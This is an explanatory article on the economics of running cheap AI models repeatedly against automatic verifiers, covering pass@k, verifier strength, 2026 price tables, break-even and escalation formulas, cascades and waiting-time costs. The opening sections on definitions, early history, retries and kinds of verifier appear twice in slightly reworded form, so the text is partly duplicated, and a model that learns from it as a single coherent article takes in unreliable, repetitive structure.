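# Running cheap AI models repeatedly against an automatic verifier: costs, long tasks and limits

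## What is a generate-and-verify loop?

In a generate-and-verify loop, an AI model produces candidate answers to a task and an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, until one passes or the budget runs out. People use these loops to write and repair software, find formal proofs, and search for faster programs. A model that fails most of the time can still produce an accepted answer if it is run often enough. Running a model many times is often affordable in late 2026, because some companies' cheapest models cost about an eightieth as much per unit of text as their most expensive ones.

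Suppose a shop's software gives orders placed on 29 February a delivery date in the wrong year. The programmer has a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with a known right answer. One of those tests now fails. A script sends the code and the failing test to a language model, which writes a patch (a set of edited lines). The script applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs the whole suite. If any test fails, the script discards the patch and requests another. It stops once every test passes.

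This loop has four parts. The model is the *generator*. The test suite is the *verifier*, which accepts, rejects or scores each candidate without human involvement. The *stopping rule* here is to stop at the first patch that passes every test, but another loop might collect twenty passing patches and keep the fastest. The *budget* limits the number of attempts, the money spent or the hours used, and without it a loop on an impossible bug would never end. An *attempt* is one complete try at a task or step, from prompt to candidate result. A coding model may open thirty files and run a dozen commands before it submits a patch, and all of that counts as one attempt.

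A *small* or *cheap* model is one with a low price per attempt compared with the strongest models on sale at the time. The label refers only to price, not to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which many companies don't publish. A low-priced model can still have many parameters. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, introduced its low-priced V4.1-Flash as the smallest model of a new family, and it has 552 billion parameters, of which between 8 and 16 billion are active at a time.

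### Early history

The modern form of the idea dates from 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and graded it by running its programs against tests. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems with one program per problem, and 70.2% with 100. The paper reported these results as pass@k, a measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019), and introduced a better way to estimate it. Arithmetic word problems have no test suite, so Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a second model to judge the first one's solutions. Their system wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one the judge ranked highest, which raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In 2022, DeepMind's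 AlphaCode applied mass sampling to programming contests. It generated huge numbers of programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted a handful of the rest.

### Ways of trying again

Asking a model the same question twice helps only if the second answer can differ from the first. It usually can, because a language model picks each next word at random from several plausible ones. Marie (2026) explains in *How to Reduce LLM Inference Cost and Improve Accuracy with Pass@k* that a small change early on can lead to a very different full answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. A low temperature keeps a single attempt close to the model's safest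 guess, but more variety helps across a hundred attempts because only one of them has to be right.

*Independent* retries all start from the same prompt, so the model writes the fifth patch for the leap-day bug without seeing how the first four failed. A *feedback* retry adds the rejected patch and the error message to the next prompt. The message might say that the test expected a date in 2028 and got one in 2027. This can help the model find the remaining fault, but it can also lead the model to persist with a wrong diagnosis and spend six attempts refining a patch to the wrong function, when a fresh attempt might have changed a different one. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula doesn't hold for feedback retries, because feedback changes p from one attempt to the next.

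Independent attempts can run in parallel or in sequence. Twenty parallel attempts take only as long as the slowest one, but the user pays for all twenty even if the second would have passed. A sequential loop stops at the first pass, so the user doesn't pay for the remaining attempts but has to wait for each attempt in turn. Feedback retries have to run in sequence because each one uses the error message from the previous attempt. Many set-ups combine the two by running several sequences of retries in parallel, each using its own error messages.

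### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ widely in how much a pass proves. The strictest are proof checkers and other exact checks. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the rules. A claimed factorization of a large number can be checked exactly by multiplying the factors. Passing an exact check shows that the claim is true as written, for every case it covers, but the formal statement may still not match what the user meant.

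Passing a test suite shows only that a program behaves correctly on the inputs tested. The Codex problems had an average of 7.7 tests each. In the running example, a patch that hard-codes the answer for 29 February 2028 would pass any suite that tests no other leap day. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that such checks depend heavily on the quality of the tests and work only for code that runs.

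A test suite returns pass or fail, while a simulator or measurement returns a number, like a program's running time or the drag on a simulated wing. To turn that number into a verifier, someone has to choose a threshold, such as "at least 20% faster than the current version". The check then depends on both the threshold and the noise in the measurement, because noise will eventually carry a result past the threshold by luck if the loop runs often enough.

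An AI judge is a model that reads the candidate and gives either a verdict or a probability that the candidate is correct. It is the most widely applicable verifier because it can assess work that can't be run as code, such as an essay or an informal proof. It is also the least secure verifier, and I would guess most practitioners agree.

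## What is a generate-and-verify loop?

In a generate-and-verify loop, an AI model produces candidate answers to a task and an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, until one passes or the budget runs out. People use these loops to write and repair software, find formal proofs, and search for faster programs. A model that fails most of the time can still produce an accepted answer if it is run enough times. In late 2026, running a model that many times is often affordable, because some companies' cheapest models cost about an eightieth as much per unit of text as their most expensive ones.

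Suppose a shop's software gives orders placed on 29 February a delivery date in the wrong year. The programmer has a test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with a known right answer, and one of these tests now fails. A script sends the code and the failing test to a language model, which writes a patch (a set of edited lines). The script applies the patch to a fresh copy of the code and runs the whole suite. If any test fails, the script discards the patch and requests another. It stops once every test passes.

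This loop has four parts. The model is the *generator*. The test suite is the *verifier*, the procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate without human input. The *stopping rule* here is to stop at the first patch that passes every test, though it could also be to collect twenty passing patches and keep the fastest. The *budget* caps the attempts, dollars or hours, and without it a loop on an impossible bug would never end. An *attempt* is one complete try at a task or step, from prompt to candidate result. A coding model may open thirty files and run a dozen commands before it submits a patch, and all of that counts as one attempt.

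A *small* or *cheap* model is one with a low price per attempt compared with the strongest models on sale at the time. The label refers only to price, not to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which many companies don't publish. A low-priced model can still have many parameters. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, introduced its low-priced V4.1-Flash as the smallest model of a new family, but it has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active when it processes input and 16 billion when it generates output.

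### Early history

The modern history starts around 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, by running its programs against tests. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 small programming problems when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2% when it wrote a hundred. They reported these results as pass@k, a measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, for which they developed a better estimator. Arithmetic word problems have no test suite, so in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to score the first one's solutions. Their system wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one that the second model ranked highest, which raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In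 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated huge numbers of programs for each programming contest problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted a handful of the rest.

### Ways of trying again

Asking twice helps only if the second answer can differ from the first. It usually can, because a language model draws each next word at random from several plausible ones. *How to Reduce LLM Inference Cost and Improve Accuracy with Pass@k* (Marie, 2026) explains that a small change early on can lead to a very different full answer. A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to pick less probable words. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The safest guess is best when there is only one attempt, but variety helps over a hundred because only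 one answer has to be right.

*Independent* retries all start from the same prompt, so the model writes the fifth patch for the leap-day bug without seeing the first four. A *feedback* retry adds the rejected patch and the error message to the next prompt, such as a message that the test expected a date in 2028 and got one in 2027. This can help the model find the remaining fault. It can also keep the model on a wrong diagnosis, so that it revises a patch to the wrong function six times when a fresh start might have led elsewhere. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula doesn't hold for feedback retries, because feedback changes p from one attempt to the next.

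Independent attempts can run in parallel or in sequence. Twenty parallel attempts take only as long as the slowest one, but the user pays for all twenty even if the second would have passed. Running them in sequence saves money because the loop stops at the first pass, but each attempt has to wait for the previous one to finish. Feedback retries have to run in sequence because each one needs the error message from the one before. A set-up can also combine the two by running several sequences of feedback retries in parallel.

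### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in how much a pass establishes. Proof checkers and other exact checks are the strictest. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the rules. Multiplying the claimed factors of a large number is also an exact check on the factorization. Passing an exact check proves the claim as written, for every case it covers, but doesn't show that the formal statement matches what the user meant.

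Passing a test suite shows only that the program behaves correctly on the inputs the suite tries. The Codex problems had an average of 7.7 tests each. In the running example, a patch that hard-codes the answer for 29 February 2028 would pass any suite that tries no other leap day. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that test-based checks depend heavily on the quality of the tests and work only for code that runs.

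Simulators and measurements return a number, such as a program's running time or the drag on a simulated wing, rather than a pass or fail like a test suite. Someone has to choose a threshold for passing, such as "at least 20% faster than the current version". If the measurements are noisy, a loop that runs enough times will eventually cross the threshold by luck.

An AI judge is a model that reads a candidate and returns a verdict or a probability that the candidate is correct. It can assess work that can't be run as code, such as an essay or an informal proof, so it is the most widely applicable verifier, but usually the least secure. Cobbe and colleagues trained an early one. Its results improved as it ranked more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then got worse, probably because a larger set contains more wrong solutions that it mistakenly rates highly.

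A verifier can check the finished result, for example by running the test suite on the final patch, or each step along the way, for example by confirming after every edit that the program still compiles. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on models that learn from their own solutions, calls a judge "outcome-supervised" if its training labels depend only on whether the finished solution was right. Cobbe and colleagues built two such judges, one that scored only the complete solution and one that gave a running score after every word or word fragment. The second learned more slowly but ended up better. Neither had labels for individual steps, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct in training. In a long task, checking steps also creates *checkpoints*, verified intermediate states that the work can return to after an error.

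### Measures of success and failure

The *single-attempt success rate*, or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt is correct. It varies widely between tasks, even for one model. Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

*Coverage*, or pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. To estimate it for a problem, Chen and colleagues generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

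pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes 10 patches and 2 are right. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain no right patch, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 49%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The final figure is an average over all the problems in the benchmark.

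*Selection* means picking which generated candidate to submit, and it can leave the share of problems solved well below coverage. An improved version of Codex wrote at least one correct program within 100 tries for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues picked one program per problem without tests, choosing the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. For tasks with a single short answer and no tests, Marie recommends majority voting, which submits the most common answer.

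Tests can be wrong too. The *false acceptance rate* is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate. The *precision ceiling* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Final success cannot exceed this share, however many attempts the budget allows.

A *blind spot* is a task on which a model's chance of success is zero, or so close to zero that retrying is useless in practice. Blind spots are hard to identify because repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible for the model. If the model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will all fail about 61% of the time. The usual remedy is *escalation*, in which the script passes the task to a more expensive model after a set number of failures.

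The user ultimately cares about the *cost per verified success*, which is the total spending on attempts and checks, including failures, divided by the number of accepted results. Lee (2026), in *Generation Got Cheaper Again. Verification Didn't*, would also count the hours that engineers spend reviewing and correcting the accepted work. That is reasonable for software teams, but those hours fall outside the loop.

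### Tokens and prices

AI companies bill by the *token*, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that the model recognizes, such as a word, a number or even a punctuation mark. They usually charge separate rates for input tokens, which the user sends; output tokens, which the model writes; and cached input tokens, which the company's servers have already processed in a recent request. Cached tokens cost far less, which matters for loops because a coding model sends the whole conversation again each time it runs a command. DeepSeek says cached tokens often make up a large share of the cost of such work. Many models also write a long private chain of reasoning before they answer, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists that reasoning under output. OpenAI tells its business customers that a higher reasoning setting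 doesn't change the price per token but can change how many tokens a request uses.

The list prices below come from the companies' own pages between September and early December 2026: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an earlier OpenAI price list that covers Luna, and Google Cloud's page.

| Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
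|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic), prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | up to 90% off | 0.50 |

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the most expensive model costs 80 times as much as the cheapest for both fresh input and output. At Google, it costs 16 times as much for input and about 13 times as much for output. Haiku's rates rise fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which can happen in a feedback loop as old patches and error messages accumulate.

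Suppose one attempt at the leap-day bug uses 40,000 fresh input tokens, 200,000 cached tokens and 10,000 output tokens, which are invented but plausible figures. Ignoring the surcharge for storing text in the cache, the attempt costs 80 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra ($0.32 + $0.08 + $0.40) and 1.1 cents on GPT-6 Luna, about 73 times less. Running the tests adds to both costs. OpenAI rents out a small virtual computer with 4 gigabytes of memory for 12 cents per 20 minutes, with a five-minute minimum, so each check costs at least 3 cents, nearly three times the price of Luna's attempt. With the check included, Luna is about 20 times cheaper than Astra. Whether that saving covers the extra retries depends on how much less often Luna succeeds. A programmer who runs the tests on a laptop avoids the rental charge.

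Jobs that can wait cost even less, because Google charges half price for batch jobs and DeepSeek halves its rates outside peak hours. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) gives the off-peak price as 1 yuan per million fresh input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens.

These figures go out of date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by roughly 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), and by September the new Luna cost half that or less. *Small Models Have Arrived* (French-Owen, 2026) describes a pet project in which a model researches and builds a news page for a single reader. Each run cost about $1 with the previous generation of mid-priced models and about 10 cents with the July version of Luna. Prices for the top models have changed less. Fable 5.2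 costs a fifth less than the version before it, and Gemini 4 Argon doubled in price on 1 December, when a promotion ended.

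## When do many cheap attempts cost less than one expensive run?

A cheap model costs less overall when its lower price per attempt more than offsets the cost of the extra attempts it needs. This depends on the price of each attempt, the price of each check and how often a single attempt succeeds.

### Cost per verified success

Let c be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the success rate. Assume for now that the verifier never makes a mistake, that attempts are independent, and that the loop runs until one passes. The first attempt and its check always cost c + v. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the loop faces the same expected cost all over again. The expected cost E therefore satisfies

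E = (c + v) + (1 − p)E

and solving for E gives

E = (c + v) / p

A model with p = 0.2 needs five attempts on average, so the average cost per success is the price of five attempts and five checks. About 11% of tasks will still have no accepted result after ten attempts. A cap on attempts doesn't change the cost per success if p is the same for every task, because it reduces spending and successes by the same proportion.

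*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without a separate term for checking. It defines a model's cost-of-pass on a problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt is correct. This is infinite if the model never solves the problem. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives an example on its page *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)*. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the model cost $232.36 to run and solved none. On ScienceAgentBench, it solved 19 of 102 tasks (18.63%) for $2.66 in total, or 14 cents per success.

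Erol and colleagues then define a problem's "frontier" cost as the cost of the cheapest option available, including a human expert, whose cost they estimate from typical pay and working time. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, each with the expert as a fallback wherever hiring one would be cheaper. For two-digit addition, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.00005 per problem, and OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, cost $0.019, about 400 times as much. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students, o1 was cheaper, at $2.85 per problem compared with $15.33 for Llama, both with the expert as fallback.

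Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting and self-refinement, in which a model revises its own answer, rarely saved enough to justify their cost. This isn't evidence against loops with a good verifier, because a sequential loop can stop as soon as an answer passes, which avoids the cost of further attempts. Majority voting requires paying for every answer, and self-refinement has no outside check to end it.

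### The break-even condition

Label the cheap model 1 and the expensive model 2. The cheap model has the lower cost per success when

p₁ / p₂ > (c₁ + v) / (c₂ + v)

The left side is the cheap model's success rate relative to the expensive model's. The right side is the cheap model's price relative to the expensive model's, with the cost of the check included in both.

Suppose a cheap attempt costs $0.05 and succeeds 20% of the time, an expensive attempt costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time, and each check costs $0.01. Including checks, the cheap model costs an average of $0.06/0.2 = $0.30 per success, and the expensive one costs $1.01/0.8 = $1.26. The cheap model would cost less per success as long as its success rate stayed above about 4.75%.

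If the price of a check rises to $0.50, perhaps because each candidate needs a long simulation, the cheap model costs $2.75 per success and the expensive one $1.88. The order reverses because the cheap model needs five checks per success and the expensive one only 1.25. The two models cost the same per success when a check costs about $0.27.

In the leap-day example, an attempt cost 1.1 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 80 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra, and each check on a rented computer added 3 cents. Luna is therefore cheaper per success if it succeeds more than about a twentieth as often as Astra. If the programmer runs the tests on a laptop for free, Luna needs to succeed only about a seventy-third as often.

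An AI reviewer can make checking much more expensive. If the reviewer is an expensive model that reads as much as it would to do the task itself, a check costs about as much as an expensive attempt. To cost less overall, the cheap model then has to succeed more than half as often as the expensive one, however low its price. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, calls this problem "the verification tax". Mane suggests having the reviewer read only the specification and the changed lines, which are far shorter than what the cheap model read to make the changes.

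At current prices, a cheap model can often make many attempts for less than the cost of one expensive run. Aleinikov's *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much per token as Sonnet 5.5 and scores 72.4% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. Even if Sonnet solved every task at the first attempt, Haiku would cost less per success unless it used more than about 14 times as many tokens per attempt, ignoring the cost of checks. However, this estimate is based on Haiku having a 72.4% chance of solving every task. If it instead always solves some tasks and never solves the others, retrying won't help.

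### Why average success rates mislead

Suppose a cheap model succeeds on 39% of attempts at half of the tasks and 1% of attempts at the other half. An easy task then costs $0.15 on average and a hard one $6.00, so the average cost per solved task is $3.08, more than twice the expensive model's $1.26. The average success rate is 20%, as in the example above, and putting that average into the formula gives only $0.30. This estimate is about a tenth of the real cost because it divides by the average of p, while the expected cost depends on the average of 1/p, which the hard tasks dominate.

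The gap can be infinite. The Beta distribution, often used to describe how a probability varies from task to task, has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(0.2, 0.8) again has a mean of 0.2, but most tasks have success rates near 0 or 1. About 17% of tasks have a success rate above 50%, 37% have one below 1%, and 6% have one below one in a million. At six cents per attempt, solving a task in that last group would cost more than $60,000 on average.

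Under this distribution, unlimited retrying has an infinite expected cost, even though every task has some chance of success, because the average of 1/p is infinite. Near p = 0, the density is proportional to p^−0.8, so averaging 1/p means integrating p^−1.8, and that integral grows without limit as its lower end approaches zero. For any Beta(a, b), the average of 1/p is finite only when a is greater than 1, and it then equals (a + b − 1)/(a − 1). Here a is only 0.2. The next section considers whether real tasks follow such a distribution, but even the two-group example shows that a retry loop needs a stopping point.

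### When to escalate

A script usually can't tell in advance which tasks are hard, but every failure is evidence about the current one. If success rates follow Beta(0.2, 0.8), then Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next attempt will succeed after n failures as

0.2 / (1 + n)

This is 20% before the first attempt, then 10%, 6.7%, 5% and 4%. It falls because the easy tasks have already passed and the remaining ones are harder on average, not because the model is getting worse.

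One more cheap attempt costs c + v. If it succeeds, it saves the whole expected cost of the expensive route. The script should therefore try again only while

(updated p) × (cost of the expensive route) > c + v

With the original numbers, the expensive route costs $1.26 and another cheap attempt costs 6 cents. After three failures, the estimated chance that the next attempt succeeds is 5%. The expected saving is 5% of $1.26, or 6.3 cents, so a fourth attempt is barely worth making. If that fails too, the expected saving from a fifth falls to 5.1 cents, which is less than the attempt costs, so the script should switch to the expensive route. Considering only the next attempt is enough, because each failure lowers the estimated chance of success, and later attempts therefore can't have a higher expected saving.

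The table shows the expected cost per solved task for different limits, with the cheap model always going first.

| Cheap attempts before escalation | Share of tasks that reach the expensive model | Expected cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1.26 |
| 1 | 80% | $1.07 |
| 2 | 72% | $1.02 |
| 4 | 64% | $1.00 |
| 10 | 54% | $1.08 |
| 20 | 47% | $1.30 |

The first attempt provides most of the saving. Limits of three, four and five attempts give almost the same result, so a rough guess at the right limit is enough. Allowing twenty attempts costs slightly more than going straight to the expensive model. The best policy saves about 21%, far less than the 76% estimated from the average success rate.

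This calculation assumes that the expensive model still succeeds 80% of the time on tasks the cheap model has failed. That is probably too optimistic, because a task that one model fails is often hard for another. If the expensive model succeeded on only 40% of attempts at these tasks, its route would cost $2.53 and the rule would allow eight cheap attempts before escalating. Escalating would also save less than the table shows.

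*AutoMix* (Madaan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) divides questions into "simple" ones that the small model can answer, "complex" ones that only the large model can answer, and "unsolvable" ones that neither can. An ideal system would escalate only the complex ones. To limit spending on the unsolvable ones, the script needs a second limit, based on what a solution is worth. For example, if fixing a bug is worth $50 and the expensive model's updated chance of fixing it is 1%, another attempt costs $1.01 but has an expected value of only 50 cents.

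### Cascades in practice

Researchers call a sequence of increasingly expensive models a *cascade*. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) traces the economic version to FrugalGPT, a 2023 system by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. FrugalGPT learns what order to try the models in and stops when a cheaper model's answer seems good enough. A *router*, by contrast, chooses one model before seeing any answer.

Many cascades handle questions that have no automatic check, so they estimate whether an answer is right. In AutoMix, the small model checks its own answer against the source text, and a second procedure decides whether to trust that judgement. Every question costs two small-model calls, plus a large-model call if the system escalates it. Madaan and colleagues priced a small-model call at 1 unit and a large-model call at 50. On questions about non-disclosure agreements, the small model scored 40.1%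 and the large one 55.5%, while the best-value version of AutoMix scored 43.5% at a cost of 6.7 units. AutoMix gained nearly twice as much accuracy per extra unit spent as switching entirely to the large model, but it gained only 3.4 of the 15.4 points available. On multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories, no version of AutoMix gained more per extra unit than switching entirely to the large model.

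*RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why estimated quality is a weak basis for deciding when to stop. If the estimate is close to the threshold, a small error can turn "stop" into "continue", while a much larger error changes nothing if the estimate stays on the same side. A more accurate estimator can therefore make worse decisions. In the paper's comparison across ten benchmarks, FrugalGPT averaged 66.4, against 65.1 for GPT-5 alone, and cost only 0.4% less. The paper proposes a competing system, but the saving is still disappointing given that there were thirteen models to choose from, some of which cost less than a tenth as much as GPT-5.

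A reliable check makes it easy to decide when to stop. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested "naïve laddering" with eight models. Each model ran at its lowest reasoning setting, then ran again at its highest only if the first result failed an external check. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving was 25.3% on AIME 2026, 41.5% on graduate-level science questions and 15.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. These figures include the cost of both runs when the first one fails.

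On Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands, all eight models solved more tasks with the ladder, but only four of them cost less. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. The higher success rates are largely a product of the design, since the ladder gives each task a second chance and fails only if both runs fail. The savings are more informative, because the ladder could easily have cost more. Leaving out the cost of the check, it saves money only if

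(success rate at low effort) × (cost at high effort) > cost at low effort

The escalation rule also applies to effort settings within one model. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sol solved at every setting, extra-high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort. At that ratio, trying low effort first saves money only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. Two different models can differ in price by a factor of 80, so trying the cheaper one first can save money even with a much lower success rate.

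Marie made a similar comparison by running the open model Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning on and off. It estimated that the model could answer five coding problems without reasoning in the time it took to answer one with reasoning. The single-attempt success rate was almost the same in both modes, at about 74%, and two attempts without reasoning raised it to 81%. A sequential loop would need the second attempt only for the 26% of problems the model failed the first time, so it would generate about a quarter as much text per problem as a single run with reasoning.

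In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) tested cheaper models on a banking benchmark, adapting the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one configuration, routing difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success at three budget levels, on tasks held back from the tuning. The reported costs leave out developer time, which matters for small workloads. If a frontier run costs $1 and its replacement costs 7 cents, it takes about 1,075 runs to recover $1,000 of developer time spent on the instructions. The method also needs some way to tell successful runs from failed ones, so it doesn't replace a verifier.

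*Inference-Time Distillation*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, describes a way to save some of that time. An expensive "teacher" model completes a small sample of the tasks, and a cheaper "student" model handles the rest with relevant examples of the teacher's work in its prompt. The system decides when to call the teacher by checking how well the student's own answers agree. The method avoids hand-tuned instructions, but agreement is weaker evidence than a passed test because a model can make the same mistake every time.

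### Why a low token price can mean a high bill

In the formulas above, c is the cost of a whole attempt, which depends on both the token price and the number of tokens. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the cost of every pair of models on each set. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%). The paper's May 2026 revision covered 12 sets, including tasks for agents, and raised the share to 32%.

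Gemini 3 Flash's input and output prices per million tokens added up to $3.50, compared with $15.75 for GPT-5.2, yet the full set of tasks cost $643 on Flash and $527 on GPT-5.2. This was mainly because Flash used more hidden reasoning tokens. On one contest problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Flash used 11,749. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, the number of reversals, where the model with lower token prices cost more to run, fell by 70%.

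Some cost gaps in the same data are wider than the gaps in list price. Claude Opus 4.6 had five times the list price of Claude Haiku 4.5 but cost about 21 times as much to run, at $768 against $37. A large price gap is also hard to reverse through differences in token use. Across all the tasks, Flash used almost nine times as many reasoning tokens as Opus, which would not be enough to cancel the eightyfold price gap between today's most and least expensive models at OpenAI or Anthropic.

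These figures don't account for how many tasks each model solved. As Moon points out, Chen, Zhang and colleagues analysed cost separately from quality and ran each model at only one reasoning setting. A model with a higher bill might also have solved more tasks, so comparing cost per success would require dividing each bill by the number of correct answers.

An agent's cost also depends on how many turns it takes. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the newer Sonnet 5, whose tokens cost 33% less, on 150 agent tasks covering software upgrades and architecture and design work. The results were mixed. At a 33% discount, a model costs more per task once it uses more than about 1.5 times as many tokens, and a longer run can easily use that many.

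Extra turns are expensive because an agent resends the whole conversation every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 110,000 input tokens over ten turns and 420,000 over twenty, so doubling the turns almost quadruples the input. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but doesn't slow its growth. Mane cites telemetry from the company Vantage that attributes about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session to input.

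Sun and colleagues found that switching reasoning off can raise the bill. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 5.4 calls with low reasoning and 21.5 with none. Running without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much, because the input for the extra calls cost more than was saved on reasoning. Very high effort can also lengthen a run. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort, and the number of calls nearly doubled.

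Failed attempts may also cost more than successful ones, as Sun and colleagues note from earlier research on software agents. A model that is stuck can keep opening files and running commands until it reaches its limit. In that case, the formula needs separate costs for success and failure:

E = c_success + v + (1/p − 1)(c_failure + v)

If failed attempts cost twice as much as successful ones in the original example, the cheap model's cost per success rises by two thirds, from $0.30 to $0.50, and the expensive model's rises by a fifth, from $1.26 to $1.51. The cheap model's cost rises more proportionally because it fails four times for every success.

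Models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing models for tasks that use software tools, found that Qwen-3.5-9B split the same prompts into about twice as many tokens as GPT models did. It also found that hidden reasoning made GPT-5-nano much more expensive than its very low token price suggested. The paper's router therefore uses the measured cost of past requests instead of the list price. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

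A small trial is the safest way to estimate c, but it needs more than one run per task. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated identical requests to the same model, the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

### Waiting time and parallel attempts

Retries also add waiting time when they run one after another. If each attempt takes t minutes, including its check, and succeeds with probability p, the average wait is t/p minutes. For example, a cheap model that takes two minutes per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time would take 10 minutes on average, while an expensive model that takes six minutes and succeeds 80% of the time would take 7.5.

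Waiting time matters little for an overnight job, but its cost can outweigh the model's bill if someone is waiting for the result. Sun and colleagues priced it at the average US wage, $33.54 an hour. With waiting included, GPT-5.6 Terra's ladder on Terminal-Bench cost 19.5% less than always using extra-high effort. On the model's bill alone, it cost 4.8% less. Waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. This method counts every minute of generation as a lost minute of work, so it overstates the cost for a user who can do something else in the meantime.

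Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait but costs more. The table shows both effects for the example, where each check costs $0.01 and waiting costs $33.54 an hour. If every attempt in a batch fails, the user starts another batch.

| Method | Model and checks, per success | Average wait | Total with waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, one at a time | $0.30 | 10.0 min | $5.89 |
| Cheap model, 5 at once | $0.45 | 3.0 min | $2.11 |
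| Cheap model, 10 at once | $0.67 | 2.2 min | $1.92 |
| Cheap model, 20 at once | $1.21 | 2.0 min | $2.35 |
| Expensive model, one at a time | $1.26 | 7.5 min | $5.46 |

If someone is waiting for the result, the cheap model is a much better choice than the expensive one when its attempts run in parallel, but a worse choice when they run one after another. Most of the benefit comes from the first five or so parallel attempts. Beyond ten, the extra attempts cost more than the time they save is worth. The expensive model gains little from running in parallel because its first attempt usually succeeds.

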